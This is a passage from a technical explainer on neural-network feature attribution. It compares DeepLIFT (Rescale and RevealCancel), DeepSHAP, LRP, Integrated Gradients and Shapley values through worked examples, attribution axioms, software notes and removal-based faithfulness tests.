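The cut-off depends on the software. The *DeepLift* documentation for Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, gives a default of 10⁻¹⁰ and suggests adjusting it to the model's bit depth. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so for a neuron with values near 1, the default replaces the ratio with the gradient only when the two values are identical.

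Using the gradient can also affect the attribution itself. In the minimum network at (2, 2), the sum entering h2 is 0 at both the input and the reference, so the attribution depends on the slope the program assigns to a ReLU at exactly 0. Captum uses 0, which gives (2, 0), whereas a slope of 1 would give (0, 2). Both sum to the correct output. The Rescale attributions jump at the tie, from roughly (0, 2) when i2 is slightly smaller to roughly (2, 0) when i1 is slightly smaller. RevealCancel gives (1, 1) at the tie and changes gradually around it.

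This jump is an exception to the smooth behaviour that Shrikumar and colleagues demonstrate with the threshold unit. It occurs because the reference puts h2 exactly where the ReLU bends. In a ReLU network without biases, a zero reference puts every neuron at that point. The Rescale multiplier is then 1 for neurons that are on and 0 for neurons that are off, so DeepLIFT reduces to gradient times input. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, state this equivalence for a zero reference and activation functions that pass through the origin, but leave out the condition on biases. The condition matters because for the threshold unit, which has a bias, DeepLIFT gives 1 and gradient times input gives 11.

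### Turning an 8 into a 3

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT in 2017 on handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained a convolutional network that reached 99.2% accuracy on the test images, then used the attributions to choose which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, they computed each pixel's score for 8 minus its score for 3, then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image. They measured the change in log-odds between the two classes on 1,000 test images.

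RevealCancel produced larger changes than the other backpropagation-based methods. Replacing it with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Integrated Gradients gave similar results with 5 and 10 intervals, so it probably didn't do worse because it used too few. Guided Backpropagation distinguished poorly between the classes, perhaps because it discards negative signals. The printed example shows an image on which gradient times input or Integrated Gradients achieved its largest change from 8 to 6, so the choice of image doesn't favour DeepLIFT.

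The test suits DeepLIFT with a zero reference, because erasing a pixel also sets it to zero. However, it covers only conversions that remove ink, and a small network on centred digits is an easy case. RevealCancel helped on this task, but that gives little reason to expect it to help on photographs.

### Finding two motifs in simulated DNA

The second experiment used simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters. Shrikumar and colleagues inserted motifs, the short patterns that regulatory proteins recognise, for the proteins GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. Each motif could occur up to three times in a sequence. A network with two convolutional layers, an averaging layer and one fully connected layer learned three tasks: detecting both motifs together, detecting GATA1 and detecting TAL1.

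In each test sequence, they found the five best matches to each motif and compared each match's total attribution with how closely the match resembled the motif. The table gives the results for TAL1.

| Task | What a TAL1 match should receive | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both motifs present | a high score, and a higher one if GATA1 is also there | Rescale, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input sometimes gave strong matches zero or less; Guided Backpropagation did not reflect the presence of GATA1 |
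| TAL1 present | a high score that rises with the strength of the match | gradient times input and Guided Backpropagation rose suddenly, then hardly distinguished strong matches |
| GATA1 present | a low score | Guided Backpropagation gave positive scores |

The Guided Backpropagation and plain gradient scores in this comparison were multiplied by the difference between the input and the same background-frequency reference that DeepLIFT used.

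A network that must recognise both motifs resembles the minimum network, because neither motif is enough alone. Rescale can then give nearly all the credit to one motif. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer, where the network combines the motifs, corrected this.

Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer and Rescale in the two convolutional layers gave the best results, while RevealCancel in every layer gave noisier scores. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the convolutional neurons act as motif detectors, so when one doesn't fire, its input may be noise that should get no credit. In one sequence, the background happened to contain CAGTTG, a weak match to the TAL1 pattern CAGATG.

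When a sequence contained several copies of a motif, the copies shared the credit, so a low score for one copy doesn't necessarily mean a weak match. Because the researchers inserted the motifs themselves, they knew which patterns determined the labels, though not exactly how the trained network used them. The experiment had only two motifs and one simple rule for combining them, so it's more useful for showing how the DeepLIFT rules differ than for predicting which will work best on real DNA.

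Shrikumar and colleagues had already described a similar test in their 2016 preprint, in which a network had to recognise sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG. In the published example, the early version of DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, while gradient times input missed GATA. That version had no RevealCancel rule, so the main change tested in the 2017 experiment was the mixture of rules.

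### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP runs DeepLIFT with several reference inputs and averages the results. For K references r1, …, rK, feature i gets

φi = (1/K) · Σ Ci(x, rk),

where Ci(x, rk) is its DeepLIFT contribution relative to reference rk. Each set of contributions adds up to f(x) − f(rk), so the averages add up to f(x) minus the mean output over the references.

Koenen and Wright applied DeepSHAP to a network that predicts bicycle rentals. For one day, the network predicted 2,994 rentals, which is 1,510 below the dataset average of 4,504, but the DeepSHAP scores added up to −1,416. The totals differ because the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the mean prediction for the reference cases, and the package uses at most 100 of these cases by default. A second run with a different sample would show how much the individual scores depend on the choice of cases.

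Despite its name, DeepSHAP only approximates Shapley values. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey state that the approximation is exact for networks made of linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed reference. The minimum network, which has only these layers, is a counterexample. With a reference of zero, DeepSHAP using Rescale gives (0, 2), while the Shapley values are (1, 1).

RevealCancel doesn't guarantee Shapley values either. Suppose a unit computes max(0, x1 + x2 − 3), the input is (3, 1) and the reference is zero. Neither input alone turns the unit on, so the Shapley values are 0.5 each. The sum entering the ReLU changes by 4 and the output by 1, so both DeepLIFT rules use a multiplier of 1/4 and return (0.75, 0.25). Because both inputs increase the sum, RevealCancel divides the credit in proportion to how much each one adds.

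Averaging over references does not fix this in general, because DeepSHAP also averages whatever errors DeepLIFT makes for each reference. These errors may partly cancel, but they are not guaranteed to.

### Software and unsupported operations

Many programs offer only the Rescale rule, so "DeepLIFT scores" reported without naming the software may not come from the version that performed best in the original experiments. The original DeepLIFT package has a genomics setting that uses RevealCancel in fully connected layers and Rescale in convolutional ones. The package's catalogue page, Ecosyste.ms' *DeepLIFT*, lists Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14.0, both old, as the tested versions and shows no updates for about four years. The DeepLIFT FAQ suggests trying DeepSHAP first for unsupported architectures.

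| Software | Rules for activation functions | Limitation or special feature |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, the original package | Rescale, RevealCancel or a mixture | built for old versions of Keras and TensorFlow |
| Captum, for PyTorch | Rescale | can't reach the activation functions inside PyTorch's built-in recurrent layers |
| Koenen and Wright's innsight, for R | Rescale or RevealCancel | has an averaging option for max-pooling |
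| PyHealth, for medical models | Rescale | uses ordinary gradients for operations other than elementwise activations |

Max-pooling is difficult because the largest activation may be in a different position at the input than at the reference. Suppose two positions have values of 3 and 5 at the reference, and 3 and 2 at the input. The maximum falls from 5 to 3, so the contributions must add up to −2. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT assigns the whole contribution to the position with the largest value at the input, which is the first. But that position's value hasn't changed, so its multiplier would be −2 divided by 0.

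Captum's source code assigns the −2 to the second position, which held the maximum at the reference. The innsight package can instead treat the layer as an average of the two positions. A plain average would pass down −1.5, so the scores would no longer sum to the full change. Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to treat maximum operations.

Products also need their own rule. In the 2016 preprint, each factor's multiplier is the average of the other factor's values at the reference and the input. Captum uses the same rule. If a gate rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and a signal from 1 to 3, their product rises by 2.2, from 0.2 to 2.4. The gate contributes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the signal contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1. With ordinary gradients, the gate would get 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the signal 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, which add up to 3.4 rather than 2.2.

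The attribution can therefore depend on how the programmer writes an operation. Captum has a separate rule for PyTorch's built-in minimum function, and its formula gives attributions of (1, 1) for the input (3, 2). If the same function is built from ReLUs, Rescale gives (0, 2). The wider problem is that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for networks that compute the same function.

### Checking the result

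The completeness gap is the basic check for DeepLIFT too. Captum calls it the convergence delta and returns it only on request. DeepLIFT has no integration steps, so users can't shrink the gap by adding more, as they can with Integrated Gradients. A gap larger than rounding error usually means some operation lacks a suitable rule. In the product example, using the ordinary gradient would leave a gap of 1.2.

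In the minimum network, (0, 2) and (1, 1) both pass the check. A user concerned about how credit is divided can run Rescale and RevealCancel on the same examples, if the software supports both, and see which conclusions change.

Captum explains the output that the model returns, which is a class probability in one of its documentation examples. To explain a logit, the user has to give Captum a model that returns logits. By default, innsight ignores the final activation function.

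Setting Captum's `multiply_by_inputs` option to false returns multipliers instead of contributions. The multipliers don't generally add up to the change in output. The documentation calls multipliers "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones, although both explain a single prediction.

Captum runs the input and the reference through the model together in one batch. The model should be in evaluation mode. In training mode, dropout can switch off different neurons for the input and the reference, and batch normalisation can make their values depend on each other, so the measured differences would partly reflect the training procedure.

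### Uses in genomics and computer vision

DeepLIFT suits genomics because researchers often want a score for each letter of a DNA sequence. The usual alternative is in silico mutagenesis, which changes one letter at a time and reruns the model. Testing all three possible substitutions at each position of a 200-letter sequence takes 600 predictions. DeepLIFT needs two forward passes and one backward pass per reference, so averaging over 20 shuffled sequences takes 60 passes. In silico mutagenesis also measures something different, the effect of replacing one letter while the rest of the sequence stays the same.

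tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP* describes an implementation for genomics that is based on Captum's. It follows the common practice of calling the combination "DeepLIFT/SHAP" when one averages over several reference sequences.

An all-zero reference also causes a particular problem for DNA inputs. The four numbers at each position always add up to 1, so adding the same amount to all four weights and subtracting it from the bias doesn't change the neuron's value for any real sequence, but it does change the DeepLIFT scores. Suppose the weight for A is 5 and the other three are 4. With a reference of zero, an A gets a score of 5. Subtracting the mean weight of 4.25 from all four weights and adding it to the bias reduces that score to 0.75.

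The 2016 preprint recommends making this adjustment before using a zero reference. With the later background frequencies of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 as the reference, the scores for all four letters at the position, including the three that aren't present, add up to 0.7 with either set of weights. This is because the four differences from the reference add up to zero.

Researchers often combine attributions from single sequences to find patterns across many. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, describe TF-MoDISco, which collects short stretches with high attributions and clusters them into motifs. They add that recent models often predict a profile of activity along the sequence, which researchers must reduce to a single number before computing attributions. How they do this can strongly affect the scores.

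Nagai and colleagues also warn that additive attributions can't show interactions such as cooperation between motifs or the effect of spacing. RevealCancel has the same limit. It can give credit to both motifs when the model needs both, but it could also do so when the model only adds their effects. To distinguish these cases, a researcher can remove each motif separately and then both together, and check whether the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate ones.

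In computer vision, DeepLIFT remains a lower-compute alternative to Integrated Gradients. In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) first select a minimal set of late-layer neurons that guarantees the predicted class. They then use either method to trace those neurons back to the pixels, with a black image as the reference. Integrated Gradients needs 50 to 300 steps, while DeepLIFT needs one backward pass. The guarantee covers the selected neurons and the final layer, but not the heatmap, which depends on the attribution method and the reference.

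## Comparing what the methods assume and guarantee

For the minimum network at (3, 2), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (0, 2) and RevealCancel gives (1, 1). Both add up to the output, and nobody has the true shares to compare them with. Sundararajan and colleagues couldn't settle such questions by experiment, so they proposed axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have, and checked which methods satisfy them.

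### Six axioms

Let f be the function that the network computes, x the input and x′ the reference.

- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Sensitivity (a): if x and x′ differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
- Sensitivity (b), also called dummy: a feature that f doesn't depend on gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that return the same output for every input get the same attributions.
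- Linearity: the attributions for a·f1 + b·f2 are a times those for f1 plus b times those for f2.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes f, and the two have equal values in x and equal values in x′, they get equal attributions.

The table applies the axioms to exact calculations on ReLU networks. For the Shapley values, absent features take their reference values. LRP-0 has two columns because programs differ in whether they include a neuron's bias in the denominator.

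| Axiom | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values | LRP-0, biases counted | LRP-0, biases left out | DeepLIFT, Rescale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Sensitivity (a) | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Sensitivity (b) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Implementation invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Linearity | yes | yes | yes | yes | depends on how the networks are joined | yes |
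| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Some of these entries differ from the literature. Sundararajan and colleagues write that LRP, like DeepLIFT, uses a baseline to address sensitivity (a), but LRP-0 has no explicit baseline. In their example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the hidden neuron is off at x = 2. LRP-0 therefore assigns the whole output to the output neuron's bias and 0 to x, and the gradient with respect to x is also 0.

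*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy implementation invariance. This is true of exact Shapley values but not of DeepSHAP, which inherits DeepLIFT's dependence on how the network is built. Conditional Shapley values violate a different axiom, sensitivity (b), because they can credit a feature that the model never uses.

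Integrated Gradients satisfies all six axioms only if the slopes exist along its path. For the minimum network at (2, 2), the whole path lies where the hidden neuron h2 bends, so its slope is undefined. A program that uses a slope of 0 there returns attributions of (2, 0), as Rescale does, although the two inputs play the same role. Rewriting the function as max(0, i2) − max(0, i2 − i1) gives the same outputs for non-negative inputs, but the program then returns attributions of (0, 2). Exact ties between inputs are rare in measured data but common in data with many zeros or repeated values.

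### Conservation and completeness

LRP starts from the output f(x) and conserves it, while DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients divide the difference between f(x) and the output at a reference input. These totals are equal only if the output at the reference is zero. Sarpong and Commey state that LRP's conservation rule implies completeness and that all three methods divide the same difference, but this holds only in that case.

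A single neuron computing max(0, x + 5) outputs 6 at x = 1 and 5 at the reference x = 0. Completeness therefore requires x to get a score of 1, and both Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT assign that score. LRP-0 with the bias left out conserves the output by giving x the full 6. If the bias is included, it absorbs 5 and x gets 1, which matches the difference from the reference but no longer equals f(x).

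Biases can also make LRP miss both totals. The threshold unit outputs 0 at the reference, so both totals are 1, but LRP-0 with the bias counted gives x a score of 11. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) states the guarantee more carefully, saying that relevance is conserved except for the share that biases and stabilisers absorb.

The distinction matters most when an input lowers the output. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 5 − x) and x rises from 0 to 6, so the output falls from 5 to 0. Integrated Gradients gives x a score of −5. LRP distributes the final output, which is 0, so x gets a score of 0 even though it is the only reason the neuron is off.

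Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a reference for which the network's output is near zero, so that the attributions can be read as shares of the output. Ancona and colleagues observe that even networks with biases often produce a near-zero output for an all-zero input. One forward pass on the reference shows whether this holds for a particular network.

### One function, two networks

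Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate the failure of implementation invariance with two small networks:

- network A: max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2))
- network B: max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

The expressions max(0, x1) − 1 and max(0, x1 − 1) differ only when x1 is below 1, where both networks return 0. So A and B compute the same function. Both output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0).

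Integrated Gradients depends only on the function a network computes, so it gives both networks the same attributions. Along the line (3α, α), the output stays at 0 until α = 0.5, and then its slopes with respect to the two inputs are 1 and −1. The average slopes over the whole line are 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying them by the inputs, 3 and 1, gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5).

Rescale works neuron by neuron. In network A, the sum entering the output neuron rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2. The two inputs change this sum by 3 and −1, so they get 1.5 and −0.5. In network B, the sum rises from 0 to 1 and the multiplier is 1. The first hidden neuron, max(0, x1 − 1), rises from 0 to 2, so x1 gets 2 and x2 gets −1.

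LRP-0 with biases left out gives the same two answers. It divides the output of 1 in proportion to 3 and −1 in network A, and in proportion to 2 and −1 in network B.

The methods differ in which input's score they reduce to account for the threshold. Network A subtracts 1 after combining the inputs, so half of the change in the sum only brings it up to zero, and both scores are halved. Network B subtracts 1 from x1 alone, so x1's score falls from 3 to 2 and x2 keeps its full score of −1.

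Sundararajan and colleagues say the failure occurs because the chain rule doesn't hold for finite differences. But a factor cancels in the formula they give to show this, so its two sides are equal. Finite differences multiply correctly along a chain of neurons with one input each. The failure arises when a neuron has several inputs, because the change in its output must then be divided among them, and the result depends on where in the network that happens.

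Whether LRP passes the test also depends on how biases are treated. With biases counted, LRP-0 gives (3, −1) for both networks and so passes, but its scores add up to 2 for an output of 1. RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. The output neuron in each network has one input that raises it and one that lowers it, so RevealCancel's two-player calculation is the full Shapley calculation.

A method that satisfies linearity and sensitivity (b) must also be implementation invariant. If two networks compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a network that always returns 0. Its output doesn't depend on any feature, so sensitivity (b) requires every attribution to be 0. By linearity, the two original networks must then have the same attributions.

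Rescale satisfies linearity but not implementation invariance, so it must violate sensitivity (b). A network that computes A − B returns 0 for every input, but Rescale assigns attributions of (−0.5, 0.5) at (3, 1). If the weight on x1 is doubled in both A and B, their difference is still always 0, but Rescale violates symmetry by assigning (−1, 1) at (2, 2). These failures occur only in networks with parts that cancel, and an input whose weights are all zero always gets zero attribution.

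### Fault or information?

Sundararajan and colleagues regard the dependence on implementation as a fault. They argue that credit for an output has nothing to do with how the network is built, and that training could end at either of two equivalent networks depending on the random initial weights. Loan decisions support their view, because a refused borrower shouldn't get different reasons depending on which of two models the lender uses if their outputs match for every possible applicant.

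An engineer who wants to know how a network works may see it differently. The hidden neuron fed by x1 has a value of 3 in network A and 2 in network B, and any method that scores hidden neurons should reflect this difference. *Playing the Network Backward* compares networks by the routes relevance takes through them. This comparison distinguishes trained from randomised networks even when their heatmaps look alike.

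Input scores alone convey this information poorly. A reader who sees (2, −1) can't tell whether x1 has a large effect on the function or whether the threshold applies only to x1. The dependence is a fault when the question is about the function. If the question is about the network's internals, the scores of the hidden neurons are more informative than those of the inputs. When DeepLIFT or LRP heatmaps from two separately trained networks differ, some of the differences may come only from how the networks are constructed.

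### Gradients with a changed derivative

Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP-ε and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule are both modified gradients, in which another ratio replaces the slope of each activation function during backpropagation. In the table, σ is the activation function, z is the sum entering it and z⁰ is that sum at the reference.

| Method | Factor at each activation function | Final multiplication at the input |
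|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | σ′(z), the ordinary slope | x |
| LRP-ε, with negligible ε | σ(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (σ(z) − σ(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) | x − x′ |

The result for LRP takes one step of algebra per layer. Suppose the relevance of neuron j is its activation times a modified slope, Rj = σ(zj)·Gj. LRP passes the fraction xi·wij / zj of this to input i, so

Ri = Σ (xi·wij / zj) · σ(zj) · Gj = xi · Σ wij · (σ(zj) / zj) · Gj.

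The last sum is the modified slope for input i, so the same form holds one layer further down. Here zj includes the bias. For a ReLU, σ(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. LRP-0 with biases counted therefore equals gradient times input on any ReLU network.

Other activation functions can cause problems. A sigmoid returns about 0.5 when z is near zero, so at z = 0.01 the LRP factor is about 50, while the true slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε did not produce meaningful attributions with sigmoid and softplus networks, because the scores concentrated on a few features. Tanh passes through the origin and doesn't have this problem.

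The modified gradient is also easy to program, since one only has to override the slope of each activation function. But it has no separate rule for products, so completeness fails in networks that multiply activations.

Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the whole network along a path, while Rescale uses an average slope at each neuron separately. Ancona and colleagues found in experiments that Rescale was usually a good and faster approximation of Integrated Gradients, but not for an LSTM, whose gates multiply activations. Their paper does not contain the theorem that Sarpong and Commey attribute to them, that the two methods coincide for small changes in the input.

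*Playing the Network Backward* points out that the αβ rule falls outside this scheme because it gives positive and negative contributions separate denominators. The paper covers both the gradient and the αβ rule by describing the backward pass as a two-player game. The players start at the output and move toward the inputs, and a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. An input's attribution depends on the weight, under each player, of the routes that reach it.

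### When four methods are one calculation

Gradient times input, LRP-0, Rescale and Integrated Gradients return identical scores if a ReLU network has no biases and the reference is zero. The proof also assumes that no neuron's sum is exactly zero at x.

If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying its input by a positive number t multiplies every sum in the first layer by t. The ReLUs preserve this scaling, and so does each later layer. Therefore f(t·x) = t·f(x), and no neuron switches on or off between zero and x. The gradient is constant along this line, so Integrated Gradients equals gradient times input. Rescale also reduces to gradient times input here, as shown earlier, and so does LRP-0.

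Differentiating f(t·x) = t·f(x) with respect to t at t = 1 gives

x1 · ∂f/∂x1 + … + xn · ∂f/∂xn = f(x),

so the shared answer is also complete. Part of this result is in Ancona and colleagues' paper, and the scaling argument extends it to Integrated Gradients.

Agreement among these four heatmaps for such a network is therefore not independent confirmation. A single bias, including one that comes from folding in a batch-normalisation layer, can make the heatmaps differ. Shapley values, occlusion and the αβ rule can differ even without biases, as they do for the minimum network.

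The next table lists the scores for all the example networks, using a reference of zero where the method needs one. The earlier sections on each method derive the results for the first three.

| Method | Minimum at (3, 2) | Saturated at (1, 1) | Threshold at 11 | Network A at (3, 1) | Network B at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total to divide | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
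| Gradient times input | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 11 | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Occlusion | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Shapley values | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| LRP-0, biases counted | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 11 | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| LRP-0, biases left out | (0, 2) | undefined | 1 | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
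| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (0, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

### Two methods that are both "unique"

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both satisfy all six axioms, yet they give different attributions for the minimum network. Each also has a theorem showing that it is the only method that meets a particular set of conditions.

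Path methods accumulate slopes along some route from the reference to the input. For Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues start from Friedman's result, in the economics of cost-sharing, that these are the only methods that always satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance. They then prove that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. If one feature is ahead of another on part of the path, one can construct a function that treats the two alike but changes only on that part, so the feature that is behind gets more credit. In the product example x1·x2, raising x1 fully before x2 gave attributions of (0, 1) for two interchangeable features.

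The theorem establishes uniqueness only among methods that use a single path. Shapley values average over n! paths, each raising the features one at a time in a different order, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that such averages can also satisfy all the axioms.

The theorem for Shapley values starts from a value function v, which gives the output for each subset of features. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof. It uses simple games, each of which has the value 1 if all features in a given group are present and 0 otherwise. Features outside the group get 0, by sensitivity (b), and those in the group share the 1 equally, by symmetry and completeness. Every value function that is zero for the empty set is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its attributions. The minimum network at (3, 2) is twice the game that requires both inputs, which gives (1, 1). The saturated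 network is the sum of the two one-input games minus the game that requires both, so each input gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The two theorems use different versions of symmetry. The Shapley version applies whenever two features add the same amount to every subset of the others. At (3, 2), each input alone gives an output of 0, so the two must receive equal attributions. The version for Integrated Gradients applies only if the two features have equal values, and since 3 and 2 differ, it allows attributions of (0, 2). The choice between the methods therefore depends on whether an input's size should affect its attribution once its effect in every subset is known, which can't be determined from the axioms.

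### What the axioms can't promise

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* examines whether completeness and linearity justify this use. Linearity has a narrower meaning here. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution that its own function alone would give it.

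The theorem concerns one input x, one feature and the model's behaviour when that feature moves by at most δ. A user wants to distinguish two possible behaviours, such as a rising output and a falling one, and sees only the attributions at x. There are two main conditions:

- The reference distribution must put some weight on values of the feature outside this neighbourhood.
- The class of possible models must include functions that show either behaviour near x and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks satisfy this.

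For any complete and linear method, and any rule for drawing a conclusion from its scores, the theorem then states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the user correctly identifies that behaviour. Sensitivity is the equivalent for the second behaviour, and is unrelated to the axioms of the same name. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, a sum of 1, so the scores are not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

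The one-feature models f1(x) = x and f2(x) = 3x − 4·max(0, x − 0.5) show why. Both return 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so every complete method with a reference of 0 gives the feature an attribution of 1 at x = 1 in both models. But a small increase in x from 1 raises f1 and lowers f2, which peaks at x = 0.5. The general proof extends this to any behaviour near x and any desired attribution by adjusting the function farther away.

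The gradient distinguishes f1 from f2 because their slopes are 1 and −1. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that, in a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient can perfectly distinguish models that are sensitive to a feature from those that are not, while complete and linear methods offer no guarantee. This reverses the usual ranking, in which Integrated Gradients repairs a defect of the gradient, though each method is reliable for its own question.

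A score of zero can also mislead, because the feature may still affect the output. Sensitivity (b) guarantees only that an unused feature gets zero. For example, the function 2x − 4·max(0, x − 0.5) returns 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so x gets 0, although the slope at x = 1 is −2. The same paper criticises a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure.

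The guarantee covers the worst case, which real models might not reach, so the paper also considers curves of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for suitable references, the attribution and the slope differ in sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

The researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance at predicting whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data. On images, every method was close to chance, but each feature was a single pixel, which may hardly affect the output by itself.

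The theorem applies only to attributions that depend solely on the function, so it doesn't formally cover DeepLIFT. The example with f1 and f2 still applies to DeepLIFT, because summation-to-delta alone requires the score to be 1.

Later papers have summarised the theorem inaccurately. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties at once, but Integrated Gradients satisfies those properties. The theorem concerns what one can infer from them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem as a result about highly non-linear models and presents its own result as bleaker, because the newer result rules out standard attributions for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. But the older result doesn't require much complexity either, since the function f2 has only two linear pieces. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves a positive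 result for attributions to groups of features. In the minimum network, for example, scoring both inputs as one group gives that group the whole 2, so the score doesn't have to be split between them.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends predicting the effect of a change by specifying the change and running the model on it repeatedly. For example, a bank that wants to tell an applicant whether a higher income would help can enter several higher incomes and see what the model outputs for each.

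## Testing faithfulness by removing features

Running the model on changed inputs is also the most common way to test an attribution. If a heatmap attributes most of a prediction to certain pixels, removing those pixels should change the prediction more than removing others. Removal tests need only the model and some inputs, so they can be used even though nobody knows the true attribution. Their results depend heavily on how removal is defined.

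### A deletion curve by hand

The basic test has five steps.

1. Rank the features by attribution, highest first.
2. Replace the top feature with a neutral replacement value and record the model's output.
3. Continue down the ranking until every feature is gone.
4. Plot the output against the fraction of features removed and compute the area under the curve. A low area means that the ranking found the important features early.
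5. Repeat the test with random rankings and compare the areas.

For example, the linear model f = x1 + 3·x2 + 2·x3 outputs 10 at the input (6, 1, 0.5). Removing a feature means replacing its value with 0. Gradient times input gives the features shares of (6, 3, 1), so the test removes x1 first. The gradient is (1, 3, 2), so ranking by gradient removes x2 first, then x3, then x1.

| Features removed | Order from gradient times input | Order from the gradient | Average over all orders |
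|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 3.33 | 6 | 5 |

The gradient does worse than chance here because x1 has the smallest slope but contributes the most.

A deletion curve depends only on the order of the scores. Shares of (100, 2, 1) would get the same area as (6, 3, 1), even though the first set adds up to the wrong total. For some networks, even the order makes no difference. In the minimum network at (3, 2), removing either input reduces the output to 0, so the attributions (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0) all get the same curve. Deletion therefore can't help you choose between Rescale and RevealCancel on that network.

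### Five criteria, two winners

*RISE* (2018) defined deletion as the area under the class probability curve and paired it with insertion. Insertion starts with every feature replaced and restores them in order of importance, so a larger area is better.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega set out the formulas for three further criteria in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). Two of them test a rationale R, a set of features that an explanation singles out, such as the k features with the highest scores. With s as the model's score for the predicted class:

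- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R), where a large drop is good;
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R), where a small drop is good;
- infidelity = the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])², where φ is the attribution, I is a random change to the input, and a low value is good.

The next table shows all five applied to the linear model. The rationale is the single top feature, and infidelity is computed by setting one feature at a time to 0.

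| Criterion | Gradient times input | Gradient | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3.33 | 6 | gradient times input |
| Insertion | 6.67 | 4 | gradient times input |
| Comprehensiveness | 6 | 3 | gradient times input |
| Sufficiency | 4 | 7 | gradient times input |
| Infidelity | about 300 | 0 | gradient |

The shares do badly on infidelity because of their units. The formula multiplies each feature's score by the size of the change in that feature, so the scores need to be slopes. Removing x1 changes both the input and the output by 6, but multiplying x1's share of 6 by the input change gives a predicted output change of 36. Anyone who tests shares with this formula has to either divide them by the features' values first or describe each feature as present or absent.

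Deletion and insertion can also rank methods differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that deletion favors heatmaps that pick out a small region sharply, while insertion favors those that spread over secondary evidence. A small test on 100 ImageNet images in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) fits this. RISE had a better insertion score than LRP-ε and DeepLIFT (0.50 against 0.28 for both) but a worse deletion score (0.044 against 0.014).

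### Pixel flipping and LRP

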